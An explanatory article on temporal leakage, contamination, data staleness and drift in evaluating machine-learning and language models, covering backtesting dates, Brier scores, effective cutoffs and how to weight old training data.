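# Stale Training Data and Temporal Leakage in the Evaluation of AI Systems

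## Which dates matter, and the two errors they cause

Machine-learning systems learn from records of the past, and people then use them on later cases. A bank trains a credit model on old loans, and developers train a large language model (a system that produces text after training on very large amounts of it) on documents written before a certain date. The time gap between record and use can cause two errors. The data is *stale* if it no longer describes the world. *Temporal leakage* occurs when someone tests the system on past events and it has had access to facts that nobody could have known at the time, so its score exceeds its real ability.

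The cleanest way to evaluate a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers, but the wait can last months or years (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). Researchers therefore run a *backtest*, in which they give the system a past date, ask it about events between that date and the present, and score the answers immediately because they already know the outcomes. The result is valid only if the system used no information from after the past date.

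### Five dates

An invented example shows which dates must be kept separate. In the summer of 2025, a tester wants to measure how well a language model forecasts the economy, so they ask it, as if it were 1 March 2024, whether a certain country will be in recession by the end of that year. In January 2025, the country's statistical office first published the figure that settles the question, and it revised that figure in March 2025. The model's training data runs to June 2025.

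| Date | What it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | When the thing itself happens | By 31 December 2024 |
| Availability date | When a forecaster could first have known of it | January 2025 |
| Revision date | When the publisher corrects the record | March 2025 |
| As-of date | The past moment from which the system is supposed to predict | 1 March 2024 |
| Training cutoff | The date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains nothing | June 2025 |

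Each fact in the test has its own event date and availability date, and some also have revision dates. The test has an as-of date, and the model has a training cutoff.

The system may use a fact only if its availability date falls on or before the as-of date. It may use a newspaper article of 20 February 2024 about falling factory orders, and the output figure for the last quarter of 2023 if the statistical office published it in early February 2024. It may not use the unemployment rate for February 2024 if the office released it in the middle of March, although the unemployment itself came before the as-of date. A tester who sorted facts by event date would wrongly allow it. A report from October 2024 about mass redundancies is also excluded, even if it doesn't contain the word "recession". The tester may use the January 2025 figure only to mark the answer.

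Revisions complicate this rule because each version of a figure has its own availability date. If the office corrected its figure for late 2023 in May 2024, the system is allowed to use the February number but not the May number, though a current database will probably show only the corrected one. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer hold the original values, so a backtest set in 2000 would use numbers that no investor had seen at the time. The remedy is *point-in-time data*, which records each figure as it stood on each past date. Revisions also affect how answers are marked. If the January 2025 figure showed a recession and the March revision removed it, the right answer depends on which publication counts, and the tester has to specify that in the question beforehand.

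Of the five dates, the training cutoff is the least firm. Developers publish it to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee a clean split between training and test data. Paleka and colleagues add that the stated date may cover only pretraining (the first phase of training, on general text), while later training on people's judgements of the model's answers adds slightly newer information. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of one. When the researchers' instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a good guess, since in October the press was already discussing a November visit. The model's release date is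 a firmer bound, provided that the developer does not alter the model afterwards or give it newer facts through its standing instructions.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the model gives a recession a probability of 0.3, and a recession happens. The usual measure for such answers is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If there had been no recession, it would have scored (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Testers average the score over many questions because a single score shows very little.

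The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the probability of rain is 0.3. If he reports 0.3, his expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If he reports 0, it is 0.30, and if he reports 0.5, it is 0.25. Lower scores are better, so he does best by reporting his belief, and the same is true for any probability.

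Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores ranged from 0 to 2. On that scale the recession forecast would score 0.98 instead of 0.49, which matters when comparing scores from different publications.

The score measures how close a forecast came to the outcome, regardless of how the system produced it. A model whose training text reported the recession can give a probability of 0.99 and score 0.0001.

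### Too much of the past, or some of the future

Stale data was correct when someone recorded it but has since gone out of date. Suppose the tester puts the recession question to an older model with a training cutoff of June 2022. Its training text can't include any record of what happened in 2024, but the interest rates, prices and governments it describes are those of 2022 or earlier. Unless the tester supplies newer material, the model will rely on information that is almost two years out of date when it makes a forecast as of 1 March 2024. A real forecaster on that day would have known what had happened in the meantime.

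The model with the June 2025 cutoff has the opposite problem, because its training data includes text written after the as-of date. According to Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, a question is open to leakage when its answer became known after the as-of date and no later than the training cutoff. The recession question is open to leakage because January 2025 falls between March 2024 and June 2025. The same model's training data cannot contain the answer to a question about a recession in 2026.

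Staleness makes the system worse for its users, whereas leakage distorts the measurement. It raises the backtest score without improving performance in real use, where the answers have not been written down yet. Reducing one error can increase the other. Training on newer text makes a model less stale but puts more of the available test questions before its cutoff. Conversely, Zhang and Stadie note that a model old enough to avoid leakage on every question may be too outdated to represent the one under test.

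Leakage is older than language models and need not involve time. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". In temporal leakage, the information is illegitimate because of its date. It can enter through the training text or through documents that the system looks up during the test. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that filtering these documents by date still lets later material through, because the dates attached to them are unreliable.

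### Leakage is not contamination

People who test language models also worry about *contamination*, and the two are easy to confuse. Contamination means that the training data contained the test item itself in some form. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) separates exact duplicates from reworded items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts translations and derivative discussions. It describes several ways items get in, such as through blog posts and teaching materials that work through a test problem, or because a developer includes test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

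Temporal leakage can occur even if the test question never appeared in the training data. Suppose the tester wrote the recession question on a sheet of paper in July 2025 and showed it to nobody before the test. Contamination would be impossible, but the model's training text would still include about five months of news that treats the outcome as settled. Zhang and Stadie describe the later state of the world as producing both the outcome and the "bridge" data, which is text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff. Training on the bridge data therefore gives the model information about the outcome. *TEMPO* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a leaking model uses general knowledge of the later period and does not have to reproduce any particular passage.

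Contamination can likewise occur without temporal leakage. If an algebra problem from a test appears in the training data, it contaminates the test, but it causes no temporal leakage because its answer doesn't depend on the date. So a developer who deletes copies of the test questions from the training data removes the contamination but not any temporal leakage.

### Drift and stationarity

Data goes stale because the world that produces it changes. A change over time in the distribution that data comes from is called *drift*. For a model that learns from pairs of an input X and an outcome y, the joint distribution P(X, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines drift between two moments as any difference between the joint distributions at those moments. Its example is a program that sorts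 incoming property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for a reader who is looking for a flat.

- **The inputs change, P(X).** The portal gets a new editor and the articles are now in a different style. Articles about homes to live in are still relevant, and those about holiday homes still are not.
- **The outcome frequencies change, P(y).** A crisis leads the portal to carry more articles about homes to live in and fewer about holiday homes. The reader's interests are the same, but a larger share of the articles is now relevant.
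- **The relation between input and outcome changes, P(y|X).** The reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. An article about a cottage by the sea, irrelevant last month, is now exactly what the reader wants.

Researchers name these forms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found contradictory published definitions of covariate shift and proposed the names covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift for the forms in the order listed. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while other writers reserve it for a change in the relation alone.

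A change in the inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when the correct answer for each input stays the same. The model may have learned the rule badly for inputs that were rare in its training data, and those inputs may now be common.

When a disease becomes more common, a diagnostic model trained on older data can become inaccurate even if the disease's symptoms stay the same. In an invented example, a symptom appears in 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who do not. If 5% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has about a 30% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share to 20%, that chance rises to about 67%. A model trained on data from before the epidemic will underestimate the chance and miss people who have the disease.

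Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard a change in the relation as the hardest of the three to handle. This is partly because the change can leave no trace in the inputs. The articles that reach the property reader may look the same as last month's, and the program's mistakes appear only when the reader's reactions come in. Gama and colleagues note that methods for this kind of drift typically depend on feedback about the outcomes of earlier predictions. That feedback also has an availability date. For a recession forecast made in March 2024, it arrives in January 2025, so a model whose rule had stopped working would give bad forecasts for ten months before anyone could check the first.

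*Stationarity* is the assumption that no drift occurs, so the probabilities behind the data stay the same over time. Rolls of a die vary but are stationary, because each outcome has the same probability on every throw. If someone filed down a corner between throws, the probabilities would change and the rolls would no longer be stationary. Classical learning theory, as *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) describes it, assumes one distribution for all data points regardless of time, and many real applications violate this assumption. Training and testing on old records both depend on it, because both rely on past data to predict future behaviour. If it held, a ten-year-old loan would be as useful for training a credit model as one from last week, and a leak-free backtest on 2024 would measure how well the same system forecasts 2027. Where it fails, even a leak-free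 backtest may describe conditions that no longer exist.

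## How fast data goes out of date

No real source of data is perfectly stationary, so a model gets worse as its training data ages. To measure how quickly, researchers train a model on data up to one date, test it on data from many dates, and repeat this with later training dates. The scores form a grid. In *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), each row is a model trained on everything up to a certain period, and each column is a test period. The numbers in the grid below are invented. They give the percentage of news articles that each model assigns to the right topic.

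| Trained on data up to | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 76 |
| 2022 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 81 |
| 2023 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 87 |
| 2024 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 91 |

The diagonal (90, 91, 92 and 91) holds each model's score on new examples from the last year of its training data, which is roughly what an ordinary test measures. The cells to the right of the diagonal are scores on years after the training data ended, so they show how the model would have done in use. The cells to the left are scores on earlier years that the training data covered. They show whether training on newer articles has lowered accuracy on old ones, and in this grid it has, slightly.

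Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average of the later cells, which here is 91 − 83 = 8 points. That figure combines gaps of one, two and three years. Averaging the later cells separately for each gap gives an accuracy of 86.7% after one year, 81% after two and 76% after three, a loss of about five points per year.

Comparing cells along a row can mislead, because the articles of 2024 may be harder to sort than those of 2022 for any model, however recent its training data. Comparing cells down a column avoids this problem because every model is tested on the same articles. In the 2024 column, accuracy rises from 76% to 91% as the training data gets newer. But the model in each lower row was also trained on more data, so part of the rise may come from quantity alone. Separating the effects of recency and quantity requires models trained on equal amounts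 of data from different periods.

### What language models lose on later text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of language model twice on equal amounts of text and tested both versions on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. The stale version's training text ended in September 2017. The up-to-date version's training text included documents from the two test years, but not the test documents.

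Their measure was *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. If it gave every word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20.

The stale model's perplexity was higher than the up-to-date model's by 6.3% on one collection of news, 7.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% on a larger news collection, and the gap widened over the two test years. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the bigger gap on the larger news collection to the up-to-date model's training text, 34.8% of which came from the test years, compared with 6.3% for the smaller collection. The 16% therefore does not mean that news in the larger collection ages faster.

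A larger model did not go out of date more slowly. The researchers trained a stale model with 60% more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for a total of 448 million. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its performance worsened at statistically the same rate, and by the end of 2019 the smaller up-to-date model outperformed it. This is weak evidence about current models, some of which have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

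The stale model improved when the researchers fed it the new documents in date order and updated its parameters along the way. On scientific abstracts, its perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the up-to-date model's 21.38. On the smaller news collection, it fell only from 22.45 to 22.17, compared with 21.11 for the up-to-date model. The updates also made the model worse on older text, which later methods address by training again on some of that text.

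Perplexity is an indirect measure, since a model can predict words slightly worse and still do its job. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured performance on eight tasks instead. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on examples labeled with the correct answers. For each task, they fixed the test period and varied the period of the training examples, keeping the number of examples roughly constant. They then fitted a straight line to the drops in performance, whose slope gives the points lost per year between training and test. For the 2024 column of the invented grid, this method gives 5.1 points per year. Six of their results follow, on scales from 0 to 100.

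| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Party of a US politician, from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 |
| Main angle of a news article | 0.98 |
| Type of name in a tweet (person, organisation or place) | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

On the politicians' tweets, a model trained on data from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what random guessing would score. Part of the drop comes from a change in how often each party appears in the data. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model trained on the 2020 tweets also did worse on older ones, scoring 78.0 on 2020 and 45.8 on 2015.

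Luu and colleagues then tried a cheaper fix, training the model on recent unlabelled text before training it on the old labelled examples. Unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, whereas labelled tweets from 2020 had raised it to 78.0. On a task with scientific abstracts, unlabelled text did help, but its date hardly mattered. A model trained on labelled examples from 1980–1999 scored 57.2 on papers from 2010–2016. Extra training on old unlabelled papers raised this to 66.4, and extra training on new ones raised it to 66.8. For classifiers like these, collecting newer text is a poor substitute for labelling new examples.

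### Why there is no single rate

Luu and colleagues found that, as training data aged, performance fell about thirty times as fast on the most affected task as on the least affected. The kind of text explains some of this difference. The vocabulary of Yelp reviews hardly changed over the years studied, while that of most other sources shifted noticeably. The task also matters. Two of the tasks used tweets, but performance fell eight times as fast on identifying political affiliation as on classifying names. The signs that a tweet is Republican change with the issues of the day, whereas a person's name is still classified as a person's name in later years.

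Recently published text can contain mostly old information, as a new Wikipedia article on the history of India would. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, introduced FreshBench, a test continually updated with new text and new questions about events. They measured how well language models predicted text from successive months, using a per-character measure related to perplexity. Predictions got gradually worse on BBC news but stayed level on Wikipedia. GPT-4o classified about 500 items from each source, labelling 97.8% of the Wikipedia items as historical and 91.9% of the BBC items as recent.

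The rate also depends on the model's design. Holzinger and Colletti tested many kinds of neural network, in one case on classifying 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local features, reached nearly 93% accuracy on portraits from the same period as their training data and lost almost 14 points on later years. The simplest network, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, started at about 69% and lost only 7 points.

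Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate within a period are often the first to lose their meaning. On later years, however, the convolutional networks still averaged 79% accuracy against the simple network's 62%, so the models that decayed faster were usually the better choice. Guessing would score about 50%, and the simple network lost over a third of its lead over guessing, slightly more than the convolutional networks did. The evidence for the simpler design comes from the longest gaps, where the accuracy curves converge and cross, but by then every model is close to guessing.

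Holzinger and Colletti's result for scientific papers has a different weakness. Models that sorted papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects lost only about three points, but the trained models all worked from the output of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Even a classifier "trained up to 2005" therefore relied on much later text, so the small loss is weak evidence that this material barely ages. They themselves explain the small loss by noting that RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary.

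FreshBench includes questions about events, such as which range a president's approval rating will fall into on a given date. Zhu and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on these questions before and after its release. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 got 66% right before release and between 36% and 47% in the five two-month periods that followed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, fell from 63% to 48% and then to 23%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to decline faster. But the training text may have reported the answers to many of the earlier questions, in which case the drop is partly due to models no longer being able to recall the answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply and then showed no clear trend, which fits that explanation better than gradual ageing. The questions also differ between periods, and some periods may have had harder ones.

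### Facts, vocabulary and style

Old training data does the most harm when a model has to recall a fact that changes over time. Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 questions asking who held a certain government post in a certain country in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of a model's training text and 2019 grew. They also gave models news articles with questions about them. On 10,000 questions from 2009, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009. The two cutoffs were only a year apart, but the result makes sense because the model could copy the answer from the article.

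A model can reproduce an outdated finding even when its training text includes the newer one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight large language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence came in. The models often gave the outdated answer because the older literature dominated their training text.

New vocabulary causes a different kind of error. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were common in the test years but rare or absent before, such as "Novichok", the poison used in Britain in 2018. The stale model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 overall. It was 695 the first time a new word appeared in a document. The second time, it fell to 76 if the first occurrence was still in the model's context, and rose to over 2,700 if it was not. So a model can handle a new word, like a new fact, once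 it appears in the context. Later models still have difficulty without that help, and *YourBench* (2025) cites a study that found accuracy drops of more than 20% on terms coined long after a model's cutoff.

Style can change while the facts and the correct answers stay the same. In the yearbook portraits, hairstyles, clothing and image quality all changed over the century. Style can also become closer to the way models write. Zhu and colleagues found that scientific abstracts suddenly became easier for language models to predict around March 2024, and suggest that people had begun to write more like the models. An old model tested on such text would appear to have improved, even though it had not changed.

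In practice, language and the task usually change together. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of change because they thought it would be too hard. However, training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 recovered only 2.4 points of the loss on politicians' tweets, which suggests that new vocabulary did not cause most of it.

### Data older than the stated cutoff

All these measurements assume that the tester knows how old the training data is. For most commercial language models, the tester knows only the stated cutoff, and much of the data may be older than that date suggests. Someone who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice may get an answer based on the 2022 tax code.

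That example comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which defines a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version the model fits best. A model that has mostly read the 2019 wording of a page will give that wording a higher probability, and so a lower perplexity, than the 2023 wording. To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the researchers collected about 5,000 heavily edited pages as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated a model's perplexity on every version, averaged the results by month after dropping the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average.

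The method worked where the researchers could check it. The Pile, a public training dataset, contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from that month. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons it contained so much old text. First, most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web, and new releases of the archive contain many old pages. A release from 2023 can include Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Second, developers try to delete duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents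 in RedPajama's training data were from before 2023. Deleting duplicates can also make the problem worse. When the developers of the Pythia models removed the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia from the Pile, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from the web then made up a larger share of the remaining Wikipedia text.

The method needs the probabilities that a model gives to each word, which most companies do not disclose. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) needs only the model's answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports from 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, whose answers would have been hard to predict. The same language model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human judges. The researchers then used a statistical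 procedure to look for dates at which the average score suddenly dropped.

Some models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic states a cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop matches the stated cutoff, but the model had already been less reliable for almost two years. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers found a single drop in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff they list. Asking the model for its cutoff does not help, as it answered September 2021.

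Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training. But in their table, at least twelve models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same month. A shared factor, such as a change in the available web text or in the benchmark's questions, could produce the same pattern.

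### Knowledge later than the stated cutoff

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after the stated cutoff, even if the training text covered some of them. In the LLMLagBench results, the score of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o drops at the end of October 2023, and the model refused 99% of the questions about later events. The drop appears to closely match the model's stated cutoff.

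But the same version gave Paleka and colleagues the date of the Biden–Xi meeting, which officials announced only on 8 November 2023. Unless the model guessed, which the researchers acknowledge is possible, its training text extended past the stated cutoff and its refusals obscured this.

For a backtest, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the model's stated cutoff and the first test question. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff. Counting from the release date is safer than counting from the cutoff, because a model cannot have been trained on text written after its release. With an open-weight model, a tester can download the weights, keep the file, and be sure that the model has not changed since.

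A tester who relies on a model's release date to rule out leakage gives up all the questions about events between the effective cutoff and the release. For GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August 2025, that gap is almost two years, measured from the drop that Pęzik and colleagues detected. Users also learn little from the release date about how current a model is. To rule out leakage, a tester needs the latest date that the training data could have reached, but a user worried about staleness needs the effective cutoff for the subject in question.

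A company that offers a model only over the internet can replace it without changing its name, or add newer facts to its standing instructions, so even the release date may not limit what the model knows. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked copy of the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app, which reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. If the system can search the web, its release date doesn't limit what it can find unless the tester can reliably restrict the search by date.

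## How much weight old data should get

Training only on the newest records keeps the data current but leaves a smaller sample, which chance can distort more easily. If a lender uses only last week's loans, three unlucky defaults among bakers can make every bakery look like a bad risk. Adding older loans reduces this *sampling error* but adds *drift error*, because more of the loans come from conditions that no longer hold.

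### The best window

The simplest scheme gives equal weight to the r most recent records and drops the rest. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) derived a limit on the error this can cause. They measure drift by the *discrepancy* between two distributions, which is the largest change in expected error, among all the models the developer might end up with, when one distribution replaces the other. Earlier work measured the total change in the probabilities, which can be large without affecting any model. If a news portal starts adding a photo credit to every article, and none of the candidate models uses the credits, the discrepancy is zero.

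Suppose the discrepancy between one record's distribution and the next is never more than Δ. A record that is k steps old then comes from a distribution at most kΔ away from the one the model will face. Over a window of r records, the average is about rΔ/2. Drift can mislead the training in two ways at once, by making the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse, so it costs up to about rΔ. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The bound is therefore roughly

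excess error ≤ c/√r + Δr

Excess error is how much worse the trained model does on the next record than the best model of its kind. The number c is larger for more flexible models, and for developers who want the bound to hold with greater confidence. The right-hand side is smallest when r = (c/2Δ)^(2/3). With c = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, it takes these values:

| Records in the window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
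|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 292 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

The best window is about 292 records, but any window between 150 and 550 records keeps the total below 0.1. If drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long, at about 1,170 records, and the total would halve.

If the distribution were fixed, sampling error would approach zero as records accumulated, but under steady drift a developer with a million records cannot bring this bound below 0.088. More flexible models need longer windows because they fit chance patterns more easily. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's formula, the window doubles when the model's VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) is eight times as large.

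The bound is pessimistic, since it assumes that every step leads further away from the present. It also requires the developer to know Δ.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

Nobody knows Δ in advance, and it is hard to estimate because only the latest record comes from today's distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift at all:

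1. Start with a window of one record, the newest.
2. Compare the last r records with the last 2r. For each candidate model, calculate the average error on both windows, and take the largest difference.
3. If chance could explain that difference, double the window and repeat the comparison.
4. If the difference is too large for chance, stop and keep r. Stop also when there are too few records left to double.

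Doubling the window from r to 2r records lowers the sampling error from c/√r to c/√(2r). It adds at most as much drift error as the discrepancy between the original and doubled windows. Doubling is therefore safe while the windows agree. Once they disagree by more than noise can explain, some of the older records must come from noticeably different conditions.

A hypothetical lender tracks only the share of loans that default and allows for noise of 1/√r in a window of r loans. The first few doublings pass, which brings the window to 64 loans.

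| r | Default rate, last r | Default rate, last 2r | Difference | Noise allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30% | 27% | 3 points | 12.5 points | Double |
| 128 | 27% | 28% | 1 point | 8.8 points | Double |
| 256 | 28% | 21% | 7 points | 6.3 points | Stop, keep 256 |

Only 14% of the 256 loans from before the chosen window defaulted, so including them would have made current loans look much safer than they are.

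Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with a probability the developer sets, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If there has been no drift, the procedure uses at least half the data, if not nearly all of it, and loses almost no accuracy by checking for drift. Their bound depends on the largest difference between the present distribution and any earlier one in the window, rather than the sum of the changes between them. Drift that later reverses therefore adds less to this bound than to the formula with Δr.

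The proof requires a much larger noise allowance than the example, which limits the guarantee's practical use. For one default rate and a 5% chance of failure, a rough calculation with standard noise bounds gives an allowance of about 16/√r. The default rates of the last r and last 2r loans cannot differ by more than 50 points, so the procedure could not stop before reaching about 2,000 loans, however large the change. A lender with fewer records would have to use a smaller allowance and give up the formal guarantee.

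### Exponential discounting

A window gives a record full weight one day and none the next. With *exponential discounting*, the weight falls gradually. The developer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a record that is k steps old gets a weight proportional to γᵏ. For t records, Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson (2025), in *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting*, write the weights as

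(1 − γ)γᵏ / (1 − γᵗ)

so that they add up to 1.

Two numbers make a discount factor γ easier to interpret. The *half-life* is the age at which a record has half the weight of a new one, and equals ln(0.5)/ln(γ). The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and approaches (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) for a long history.

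Suppose that one record arrives each day and γ is 0.99. The half-life is 69 days and the effective sample size is about 199. Random variation therefore affects the model as much as if it had been trained on 199 equally weighted records, even if the developer has kept 20 years of data. If γ is 0.9, the half-life is under a week and the effective sample size is 19. If γ is 0.999, they are 693 days and 1,999 records.

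Under slow, steady drift, discounting has no great advantage over a window. With γ = 0.99, the weighted average age of the data is 99 days. A 199-day window has the same average age and the same effective sample size. The schemes differ after a sudden change. Sixty-nine days later, half of the discounted weight is on records from before the change, compared with 65% of the window. After 199 days, the window contains none of those records, but they still carry about 14% of the discounted weight.

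Discounting also affects how closely a model can track the best fit to its weighted training data. Ul Abrar and colleagues studied a model that makes a fixed number of small corrections whenever a record arrives. With equal weights, each new record gets a smaller share of the total weight than the one before, so the best fit settles down and the model's distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With discounting, a new record always has a weight of at least 1 − γ, so the best fit keeps moving, and their bound on the model's distance from it levels off above zero. Making more corrections per record lowers that level. These results do not show that equal weights give better predictions, because the distance is measured from the best fit to past data, which may itself predict new data poorly.

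The right discount factor depends on how fast the material ages. In *ANML*, a method for weighting training examples by their quality, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) suggest default half-lives of about 700 years for mathematics, 70 for established science, 7 for fast-moving machine-learning research and 1.4 for current events. They did not measure these values. Luu and colleagues' results on tweets showed that even text from one source can age at very different rates depending on the task. Instead of using these defaults, a developer can try several discount factors and compare how well the resulting models predict later data, as long as all the training data predates the test data.

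### Importance weighting

Discounting uses only a record's age. *Importance weighting* ignores age and gives more weight to old records whose inputs have become common. If only the inputs have changed, the right weight for a record with input x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In another invented example, 20% of a lender's past borrowers were self-employed, and now 50% are. Each old record of a self-employed borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If 10% of self-employed borrowers and 4% of the others default, the old records have an overall default rate of 5.2%. The weights raise it to 7%, which is correct for the new mix of borrowers.

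The lender needs to know who is applying now but not whether they will repay, which is useful when outcomes take months or years to arrive. Weighting also adds noise, because fewer records carry most of the weight. After weighting, one hundred of the old records have an effective sample size of 64.

The method cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a recession raises the default rate among the self-employed to 15%, the true overall rate is 9.5%, but the weighted records still give 7%. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that in real datasets the inputs are often not the only thing that changes. The method also cannot help with a kind of borrower missing from the old data, because there is no record to give more weight to.

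### When each scheme is best

Jeong and colleagues' own method, RIDER, allows both inputs and outcomes to change. They group past records into batches by period, such as a week or a year, and treat drift as the sum of many small, unpredictable causes. Their model divides the space of possible records into many small cells. In each period, a random factor W, which averages 1, raises or lowers the probability of each cell. The model is meant for drift that remains after the developer has dealt with predictable trends and seasons.

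If βₖ is the weight on the period k steps before the one to be predicted, the expected excess error is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σ βₖWₖ)²] + Σ βₖ²sₖ

The first term measures how much the weighted mix of past periods differs from the next period. The second is sampling error, and sₖ is larger for periods with fewer records. Three familiar schemes each minimise this sum under different conditions.

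- **Pooling everything** is best when sampling error dominates. Each period then gets a weight in proportion to its number of records, whatever its age.
- **Using mainly the newest period** is best when every period has plenty of records and each W depends on the one before it plus a fresh shock. Once the newest period is known, earlier ones add no information about where the distribution will go from there. They still help to estimate the long-run average, so they share a small remaining weight equally. If 80% of a deviation carries over from one period to the next, and there are ten periods, the newest gets a weight of about 0.82 and each of the others about 0.02.
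- **Exponential discounting** is best when records are plentiful but part of each shock fades quickly. The newest period then mixes lasting changes with temporary ones, and averaging over several recent periods helps to separate them.

All three results assume that the statistical pattern of change stays the same over time. Jeong and colleagues therefore still assume stationarity, but in how the data changes rather than in the data itself.

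In practice, a developer doesn't know which condition holds, so RIDER combines the three schemes and sets their proportions and the discount rate by testing them on held-out data. A second version sets the weights directly, using the mix of earlier periods whose averages would have best matched those of the period that followed.

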